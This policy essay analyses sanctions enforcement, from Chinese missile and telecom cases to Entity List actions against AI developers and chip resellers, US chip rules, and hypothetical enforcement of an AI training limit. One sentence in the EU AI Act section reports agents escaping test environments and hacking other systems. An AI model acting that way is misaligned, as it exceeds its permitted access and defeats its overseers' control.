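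A government that waives sanctions can still publish an honest finding about the violation. When Washington waived sanctions after China's missile pledge of November 2000, it also publicly found that Chinese sales to Iran and Pakistan required them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*. Congress could see what Chinese companies had done and what Washington had accepted in exchange for the waiver, information that outsiders don't get when officials leave a finding unfinished.

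### When a penalty hurts the enforcer's own companies

*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2015) gives a more general reason for weak enforcement. In the paper's bargaining model, a government that cuts off trade with a target also takes business away from its own companies, and foreign competitors can pick up the customers. The government may decline to enforce its sanctions to protect those companies' market share. A target that expects this has less reason to give in.

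A company can make the threat of a ban on American chips less believable by stockpiling them. Suppose Cedar Networks, an invented company in Belmark, buys $2 billion of American chips a year and can't operate without them. It has been selling electronics to a missile program, and stopping those sales would be worth $1 billion to Washington. If Cedar gave in after a three-month ban, the chipmakers would have lost $500 million in sales, and Washington might think the ban worthwhile. But if Cedar had enough chips in stock to hold out for nine months, the lost sales would reach $1.5 billion, and a foreign chipmaker might by then have won Cedar's business for good.

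Alder, the instrument maker, might need American parts just as badly but buy only $20 million of them a year. Nine months without Alder's orders would cost its American suppliers $15 million in sales, so Washington could easily keep the ban in place. Birch, the small trader, buys nothing American, so a ban on exports to it would affect neither Birch nor American suppliers.

Threats of company measures are therefore most believable against a company that depends heavily on the enforcing state but is too small for its loss to do that state much harm. Penalizing a company like Cedar can hurt the enforcing state more than penalizing a small country would, and the harm grows if Belmark's government retaliates on Cedar's behalf.

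### ZTE and COSCO

In March 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE settled charges that it had built networks in Iran with American equipment and shipped telecommunications equipment to North Korea. The case concerned trade embargoes, not weapons parts. ZTE paid $892 million and accepted a seven-year ban on buying American goods, which the Commerce Department suspended as long as the company complied with the settlement.

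The U.S. Department of Commerce activated the ban on ZTE on April 15, 2018, according to its *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees responsible, but had paid them bonuses instead.

Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had "ceased", WRVO's *As U.S.-China Trade Talks Begin, ZTE Is In The Spotlight* (2018) reported. The company also warned that the ban would hurt many American companies that did business with it, according to POGO's *Paper Cuts*. The chipmaker Qualcomm, one of ZTE's suppliers, was also waiting for China to approve its purchase of a Dutch company, NXP. NXP's shares rose 4.7 percent on news that Washington would spare ZTE, because investors thought approval had become more likely.

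Chinese officials complained about the ban during trade talks in Beijing, and on May 13 President Trump promised to help ZTE. He later said he had ordered a review of the penalties as a favor to President Xi Jinping, according to Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.3 Billion Fine to Re-Open, Trump Says* (2018). Members of both parties objected, and a Senate defense bill would have required Trump to certify ZTE's good conduct before making any deal.

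The Commerce Department lifted the ban on July 13, after less than three months. ZTE had to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior leadership. It also had to accept ten years of monitoring by a team the department chose and a new suspended ban for the same period.

Lifting the ban was only partly a failure to follow through. ZTE estimated that it lost at least $3.1 billion from the ban, which brings its total cost to at least $4.1 billion with the new penalty. Coercion is also supposed to work this way, with a penalty lifted once the company accepts strict conditions. The monitors might well do more to change ZTE's conduct than a ban that put it out of business.

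The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) describes lifting the ban as a key demand of the Chinese government, and Trump himself explained it as a favor to Xi. ZTE's managers had reason to think that Beijing could rescue them again. The prospect of rescue lowers *L* in the deterrence condition, because a three-month ban costs a company far less than a seven-year one.

The United States had a similar problem with COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping group. In September 2019 it sanctioned two of the group's tanker units for carrying Iranian oil. Oil traders avoided COSCO's ships and competed for the remaining tankers, so shipping rates rose sharply even for companies that had never handled Iranian oil. In January 2020 the United States lifted the sanctions on one of the two units. The rise in shipping rates may not have been the only reason, since the United States and China had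 signed a trade agreement two weeks earlier.

Huawei is the main counterexample. It is larger than ZTE and also bought many American parts, but it has been on the Entity List since 2019. Washington wanted ZTE to obey its sanctions, but it came to see Huawei's growth itself as a danger and was willing to let American suppliers lose sales to slow that growth. Some members of Congress already considered ZTE a security threat in 2018, but Trump was willing to make a deal.

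### The Affiliates Rule

Large companies can also weaken the effect of a listing by buying through subsidiaries. Suppose Cedar is on the Entity List and owns 60 percent of a trading firm that isn't. An American exporter could generally sell to the trading firm without the license it would need to sell to Cedar, as long as it had no reason to think the goods would end up with Cedar.

Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, the exporter would have to find out who owned the trading firm and apply for the same license it would need for Cedar. Cedar could still avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent, but it would then need other shareholders to agree to its plans.

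The rule lasted only about six weeks before Washington suspended it as part of the trade deal with China. The first suspension ran for a year, and the extension to January 10, 2027 added two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no reason for the extension in its notice, but promised to consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) treats the extension as part of the truce.

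China was more open about the exchange. On November 9, 2026, its commerce ministry extended two suspensions of its own by two months and tied both to the latest round of trade talks. One covers a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the other covers American companies on the Unreliable Entity List, to which China had added 11 names in April 2025. Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with either group, so Beijing has kept some control over the trade. The American suspension removes the new license requirement entirely.

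The two governments have thus treated penalties on companies much like tariffs, as something to bargain with. The suspension applies to affiliates of listed parties everywhere, so it also helps companies with no connection to China. A listed trader in Dubai, for example, can keep buying through a subsidiary because the US government wanted a truce with China. About two thirds of the Entity List additions in the data from Lei and colleagues concern parties outside China.

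Short extensions have some value in bargaining, because each side can quickly restore its restrictions if the other breaks the deal. They are less useful for enforcement. In early December 2026, with about five weeks left in the suspension, an exporter could not know whether the time and money spent checking its customers' owners would be wasted.

### What predicts follow-through

A target's size matters mainly because the enforcing state usually depends more on large targets. CPMIEC, the missile exporter, was a large state company, but American businesses had little need for it, and Washington penalized it almost every year. When the United States depends on the target, it is much more likely to make an exception, as Congress did when NASA needed Russian spacecraft to reach the space station. The Huawei case shows that Washington will sometimes accept harm to American interests if it wants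 to weaken the company itself.

These are only a few cases, most of them involving China, and the public record leaves out many others. When Washington does not list a company, such as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, outsiders usually can't tell whether officials lacked evidence or feared the consequences.

Legal discretion makes it easier to back down, but removing it doesn't guarantee a penalty, because officials must still find that a violation occurred. They couldn't avoid that finding after India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests, so the automatic sanctions took effect. With a secret sale of missile parts, someone in the government has to judge the intelligence and can put off doing so. A mandatory law therefore constrains a president most when the violation is public.

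Congress could require a finding by a fixed date and let the President waive the penalty only with a published explanation. Officials could still avoid an unwelcome finding by missing the deadline, if doing so had no consequences. INKSNA already sets deadlines for reports to Congress, and the State Department missed most of them for years.

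## Company measures against AI developers and their suppliers abroad

The Entity List began in 1997 as a warning about companies that might be helping weapons programs. The US government now also uses it against companies that develop AI models and companies that supply them with computing power. The suppliers usually have more to lose, because most can't operate without American chips.

### What a listing can take

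AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train models and run them for customers. Country-wide rules already require a license to send the most advanced chips to any company in China, so putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List mostly extends the restrictions to ordinary hardware, software and spare parts. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, says listed firms may struggle to get these.

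A developer can also rent chips in a foreign data center and use them over the internet. Because the chips are never shipped to the developer, a ban on exporting chips to it does little to prevent this. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chip sales to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, whether or not those companies are on the Entity List.

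The Entity List doesn't stop anyone from investing in the companies on it. Blocking sanctions would stop Americans, but Washington has rarely imposed them on AI developers. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects defense contracts. In June 2026 it grew from 134 entities to 188, adding companies including Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers. Legal experts told Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, that the list harms a company's reputation and could lead to limits on American investment. Investors seemed fairly calm. The day the list grew, Alibaba's shares fell 1.4 percent in a weak market and Baidu's rose 0.5 percent. Some of the companies threatened to sue, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026).

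A company on the Entity List can still sell to Americans, so cutting off its American customers requires another measure. In October 2026 the U.S. government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The companies' direct loss is probably small, since few agencies are likely to have relied on Chinese models. The order could have a larger effect if banks and government contractors also follow it.

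A company's staff can keep traveling after it is added to the Entity List, but visa bans and criminal charges restrict their travel, as Meng Wanzhou's arrest in Canada showed other Chinese executives. The threat of such restrictions probably worries an AI company more than a graphite trader, because AI researchers attend foreign conferences and change jobs across borders.

### What a listing cannot take

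A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and penalizing a developer afterward cannot recover the copies others have downloaded.

In the missile trade, a late listing can still disrupt a gyroscope seller's next shipment, because the company has to ship every gyroscope it sells, whereas an AI developer has to publish a model only once. If the concern is what people might do with that model, the listing has to deter the release or prevent the training. Once the model is out, a listing can only make the next one harder to build.

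A listing also cannot take away chips made in China. Alibaba, for example, is counting on its own chips to soften the effect of US limits on renting compute, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Switching to domestic chips would delay a developer's model and make it more expensive, but the developer could still build it. Suppose a developer could train a model in 60 days on 10,000 American chips, and a domestic chip does 40 percent as much work. The developer would need 25,000 domestic chips to finish on time, or 150 days with 10,000. It would also pay for more electricity and spend months adapting its software.

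### Zhipu kept releasing models

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, is the best test so far of what happens to an AI developer placed on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries in January 2025, saying their AI research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the listing would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu's later record is mostly consistent with that. In July 2025 it published the weights of GLM-4.5, a large language model. It could still raise money from the public, and in January 2026 it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to its prospectus, revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than three times that of a year earlier, although the company was still losing a lot of money. Also in January 2026, it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips.

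The listing may still have hurt Zhipu. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that the company might have grown even faster without it. Zhipu could also keep using any American chips it already had. An image model usually takes much less compute than a leading language model, so Zhipu's release doesn't show that Huawei's chips could do all of its work. But if Washington hoped to stop Zhipu from developing advanced models, the listing failed. The public record doesn't show whether it made them much more expensive to develop.

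### DeepSeek stayed off the list

DeepSeek is better known than Zhipu, and the low-cost model it released in January 2025 alarmed American technology companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

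By June 2026 the administration had listed none of them, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The list had gone without additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. DeepSeek was still not on the list in late November, when Washington added other companies.

The committee apparently thought it had enough evidence, so the delay seems to have been due to the White House's relations with Beijing. China's foreign ministry responded to the news by repeating its objection to such lists. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal".

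For other Chinese developers, the chance of a listing therefore depends more on trade talks than on their own conduct. That gives them little reason to turn down a military customer. They will probably escape a penalty if a truce holds, and if it collapses, Washington may list them even if they refused the customer. The delay has also given DeepSeek and the others warning to stock up on American goods they can still buy legally.

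### The Ding sanctions

The United States acted against smaller companies during the same period. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A San Francisco jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI trade secrets from Google while secretly working with two companies in China. The judge later threw out the espionage counts and gave Ding a 12-month prison sentence, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

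One of the five is Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded. The department said he had promoted the company by claiming that it could replicate Google's computing infrastructure. Another is MiraclePlus, a start-up program that gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The other three have links to MiraclePlus.

Including the investor may be the most useful part of the sanctions. Zhisuan is a start-up built around one man, so its founders could register another company as easily as a missile-parts trader could. An investment program has to protect its reputation and its other companies, some of which may want American customers or partners. The sanctions could prevent some thefts if they lead investors to ask where a founder's technology came from, but they can't undo what Ding's colleagues may already have learned from the stolen files.

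Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It's too early to know whether any of the five has changed its conduct.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore unit

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. Liang cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China.

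On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A person close to Alibaba said Apex had agreed in January 2024 to rent computing power from Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance that June, and that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).

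Companies that rent out AI chips often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy any, so a large deposit is normal. Alibaba's money probably helped pay for the chips, but the deposit doesn't show that any of them went to China. The Commerce Department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule includes no claim that a diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the decision.

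The penalty came late, although the Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. That October, Senator Cotton asked the department to look into Megaspeed's ownership, in a letter reproduced in swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). The listing came 13 months after the letter and about two weeks after news reports about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

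Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government required a license. Nvidia can do more than a bank that closes a trader's account, since Megaspeed has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips. But most of the hardware had probably arrived by then, and chips already in a data center keep working. The listing can still make repairs and expansion difficult, and it may frighten away lenders and customers.

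Some of the companies may also be easy to replace. Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, had moved its registered address to an office where a reporter found an interior design firm. With the Affiliates Rule on hold, the Commerce Department had to name each company separately, so a new affiliate would not be covered until it was named too. The department did include Megaspeed's former name, 7Road International, as an alias.

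The United States put Alibaba's Singapore unit on the Entity List but not the parent company, much as China had sanctioned "Boeing in St. Louis" but not the rest of Boeing. The parent company can still buy the American goods it could buy before, and restrictions on one subsidiary are unlikely to change its plans.

Singapore is Megaspeed's home state, but the chips went straight to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said this complicated Singapore's own investigation, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, adding that the government doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. Singaporean police had helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. Wong also said Singapore had asked Washington for information and not received all of it.

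Singapore therefore seems more likely to police its companies than to protect them, though it investigates only breaches of its own laws. Sharing the evidence would have few drawbacks for Washington compared with another country-wide restriction, unless it exposed an informant or damaged the criminal investigation. If Singapore received the evidence and still did nothing, Washington would have a much better case for penalizing it.

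### Did Chinese developers fall behind?

The best Chinese models were somewhat behind the best American ones in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best with published weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may be wider for some skills. In October the research group Epoch AI put models with published weights six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

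The Entity List is a poor explanation for this gap, because Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was not on it. American rules on advanced chips are a more likely cause, since they cover both listed and unlisted Chinese companies. But the best American model with published weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's estimate, even though no export control kept chips from Amazon. Some of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as money, talent and how much a company wants to compete at the frontier.

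The estimates also compare open models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with the United States. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a Chinese developer may also have held back its best model. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of training on answers from American models. If this is common, Chinese models could stay close behind American ones even while a chip shortage seriously harmed their developers' own research.

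A better test would compare listed and unlisted Chinese developers before and after a listing, as Ahn and Ludema did with Russian companies. But they had hundreds of sanctioned companies, while too few of China's leading model developers have been listed for an average to mean much. Zhipu may also differ from Moonshot and DeepSeek for many reasons unrelated to US policy.

### When the developers abroad are American

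For the European Union, the leading AI developers abroad are mostly American. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe as much as $1.5 billion.

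The EU has an advantage over American developers that the US government lacks over Zhipu, because those developers want to keep their European customers and EU law sets out what they must do to keep them. A developer on the US Entity List can apply for removal, but DeepSeek's case suggests that a developer's conduct may not decide the outcome.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could penalize a developer over a model it sells but not over an accident during the model's development.

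Washington has treated earlier European penalties on American technology companies as disputes between governments. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That December the EU fined the social network X €120 million. The US Trade Representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's digital rules, from entering the United States. Those disputes were about online platforms and taxes, so they are only a rough guide to what Washington would do over the AI Act.

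A fine is a more believable threat for the Commission than a ban, which would also take the model away from the European companies that use it. Even a fine could be expensive for Europe if the US government responded with tariffs. But an American developer with enough European customers might comply even while the US government was still objecting. Many European companies left Iran in 2018 against their governments' wishes because they needed the American market.

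## Country measures and the design of penalties in an AI agreement

Four days before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department put into effect a rule that covers data centers around the world and most buyers of advanced chips in five countries. Officials don't have to build a case against each company before applying it.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips abroad that they can't import without a license. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American officials had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that their export rules didn't cover computing power provided over the internet.

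Following an executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The bureau uses the new term for ordinary AI chips and models, not for machines smarter than people.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company wants to buy 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips and rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. A seller that knows about the plan now needs a license, because the data center would supply "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. Officials review applications case by case.

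According to Morrison Foerster, the cloud company would still need a license to switch to the Beijing developer after first renting the chips to Japanese customers, or to buy the chips inside a foreign-made server. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

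"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* quotes a White House estimate from January 2025 that equated 26.9 million with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which works out to about the same score per chip.

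AMD's MI325X is faster, so it takes about 575 of them to reach the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) puts both chips below 21,000, so 571 of either are always under the threshold.

The Japanese company could therefore rent the Beijing developer 700 H200s without a license, but not 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 between two sites wouldn't avoid the license requirement if the sites are networked to work as one. The developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model for customers.

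The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the data center has no Chinese customers. Companies with an American parent are exempt, though they still need a license to rent significant compute to Chinese companies. The exemption makes sense for enforcement because American courts can reach the managers and assets of a company like Google, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

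The bureau has threatened to penalize countries that "tolerate evasion", but in the rule's summary it doesn't define the phrase or explain how the five listed countries could get off the list. It can also add countries.

Governments had little time to ask, because the bureau released the rule on November 16 and put it into force on November 19. An "interim final" rule like this one can skip the usual notice and comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A rule written that close to the White House might be easy to trade away in talks with Beijing, as happened with the Affiliates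 Rule.

### How the five governments responded

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking Washington for official details of the AI chip restrictions. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once he had them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

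In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Sixteen months later, the United States put Malaysia on the list anyway. Other governments could conclude that adopting their own controls won't keep them off the list, which would give them less reason to adopt any. But the permit requirement may not have stopped much of the trade. In November 2026, the ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia, so the United States had grounds to doubt the enforcement.

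Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He refused any such limit on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The November rule mainly concerns chips entering Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks.

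Thailand came closest to promising what Washington wants. Its vice minister for commerce said the country didn't want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centers (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no chips.

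Two Singaporean ministries issued a joint statement that they were studying the details, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports.

Brazil's government was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule could affect private data centers as well as the government's purchase of a supercomputer. It isn't clear why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a project under construction at the port of Pecém as the most likely explanation. If Brazil's government doesn't know why the country was listed, it can't easily fix the problem.

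These statements are at most a few weeks old, so they don't show what the governments will do. In 2007, when Washington had proposed a diversion label but not yet imposed it, the UAE promised an export control law within two weeks. But the penalty on the five governments is already in force, so Washington has to persuade them that better policing will get it removed.

### Certifying governments

An international agreement could set out those conditions in advance. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Certification could also require a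 country to apply these trade rules, so one that broke them could lose its certificate.

Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and the international effort against money laundering, where outsiders already assess how well governments police their own companies. An international organization would assess and certify perhaps 200 governments rather than every company that trains a model. A developer couldn't escape regulation by moving to a country with no rules, because it would lose its foreign customers and chip suppliers. Honest companies in an uncertified country would suffer the same losses, which would give them a reason to press their government to regulate.

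The plan depends on members carrying out the penalty. Refusing imports from a small country costs them little, but refusing every Chinese or American product made with AI, now a large share of all products, would be extremely expensive. Members would also struggle to tell which products were made with AI. They would be tempted to certify an important country regardless of what its inspectors did. And the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate even if a military laboratory there trained a model above the agreed limit.

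A U.S. rule from January 2025 had a similar incentive. It would have limited most countries to a quota of 790 million in total processing performance, or about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double the quota through an arrangement with the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. The quota would have restricted many more countries than the new list of five, but a government at least knew it could get more chips by reaching an agreement with Washington.

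A draft treaty from 2025 goes much further on penalties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. To delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, the coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations and track AI chips to verify the ban. Members would normally respond to violations with measures such as trade restrictions, but as a last resort they could sabotage or even attack a data center.

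The November rule was not designed to enforce a limit that low. Chips at the rule's threshold of 12 million can do 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, they would reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days. A Chinese developer could therefore exceed the treaty's limit using rented chips without the company renting them out ever needing an American license.

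The two proposals would punish different failures. Under certification, a country can lose access to chips because its regulation is weak, even if no developer there has done anything dangerous. The draft treaty focuses on the dangerous activity itself, so the penalty may come later, but the accusation is easier to state.

### A training run above the limit

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the 2025 draft. Dogwood, an invented developer in Belmark, secretly starts a run of five times the agreement's limit on 20,000 H200s. With the chips at 40 percent of their capacity, the run passes the limit after 15 days and would finish after 72. Inspectors discover it on day 30, when it has reached twice the limit, and have 42 days to stop it before it finishes.

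The members could list Dogwood. They would stop selling it chips and spare parts, and their banks would probably close its accounts. But Dogwood already has the chips it needs, and a few broken ones would delay it by only a day or two. The listing would make its next model harder to build.

They could instead threaten Belmark with a chip embargo and tariffs that would cost it $20 billion. Belmark's government could end the run in an afternoon by cutting off the electricity. Suppose it values the finished model at $8 billion and expects a 60 percent chance of the penalty if it does nothing, against 10 percent if it stops the run. Stopping would reduce the expected penalty by $10 billion, which is more than the model is worth to it, so it would cut the power. If it valued the model at $15 billion, it would let Dogwood finish. Carrying out the threat would also hurt every hospital and university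 in Belmark that buys chips.

The members could combine these responses by listing Dogwood first and then escalating, but the deadlines would have to be far shorter than those in nonproliferation law. The 1994 nuclear law allows a home government an initial 90 days, which would end on day 120, seven weeks after the model was finished. With a one-week deadline, the members could list Dogwood and give Belmark the evidence on day 30, then impose the embargo on day 37, with five weeks of the run left.

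Acting quickly increases the risk of punishing an innocent country. The members could reduce that risk by first demanding a three-day pause while inspectors check the chips. If an hour of computing on each chip is worth $3, the pause would cost about $4.3 million, which the members could repay if the accusation turned out to be false. A refusal to pause would also be strong evidence against Belmark.

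Imported chips matter less to the current training run than to later ones. If Belmark made its own chips, a $20 billion penalty might shrink to $4 billion. Belmark would then let Dogwood finish an $8 billion model even if the penalty were certain, unless the members added higher tariffs on other goods. If Dogwood rents its chips abroad, they matter more to the current run, because the foreign data center could cut Dogwood off the same day. A penalty on the company would then be the fastest of the three responses.

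Chinese developers still seem to depend heavily on American chips. In November 2026, buyers were paying smugglers up to $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

The case also changes if Belmark's government controls Dogwood. A private developer may have hidden the run from the government, which should then get a chance to see the evidence and act. But if the defense ministry ordered the run, listing Dogwood first wastes a week, and sharing the evidence may only teach the ministry how to hide the next run. The members should then go straight to measures against the government, though it probably values the run highly and will be harder to sway.

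How soon the harm would follow may matter most. If the finished model would become dangerous only after years of further work, the members would have time to list Dogwood, negotiate and escalate slowly. If it could cause a disaster within days of completion, an embargo that starts to hurt next year could work only as a threat. The members would need to agree on the penalty before any violation, so that nobody could delay it with a vote on day 30. The best argument for the last resort in the 2025 draft, an attack on a data center, is that even a penalty agreed in advance might be too slow, but such an attack could start a war over a mistaken accusation.

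### Where the comparison with weapons suppliers breaks down

The weapons record applies most directly to the companies that supply chips and compute. Many are small trading or cloud firms that, like suppliers of missile parts, can reopen under a new name. The November rule addresses part of this problem because it applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent is located, so it covers a new subsidiary of a Chinese developer from its first day. A front company with a Thai owner on paper could still evade the rule.

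Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop a bomb program already under way probably applies to AI too. Belmark would find it easier to forbid a training run than to abandon one that is half finished and already paid for.

AI developers are harder to replace than missile-parts traders. When Washington lists a trader, a competitor can fill the order. Very few companies can train a leading model, so stopping one could matter a great deal, and that company would struggle to hide 20,000 chips by changing its name. But its size also makes it valuable to its home government and its chip suppliers. Washington gave ZTE relief after three months, and a leading AI developer could expect at least as much help.

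With so few developers, the enforcing states would also get little practice at imposing penalties. The United States has penalized weapons suppliers hundreds of times, so a trader can guess from the record what will happen to him. An AI agreement might face its first serious violation with no such record. If the members did not penalize that violation, other governments would have good reason to expect the same treatment.

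A late penalty also does less against an AI model than against a missile program, because weights can be copied and don't run out. Even stopping the run on day 37 would leave Belmark with a partly trained model at more than twice the limit. Belmark could keep that model and finish training it later. An agreement would have to require Belmark to delete the weights or hand them to inspectors, but the inspectors couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy.
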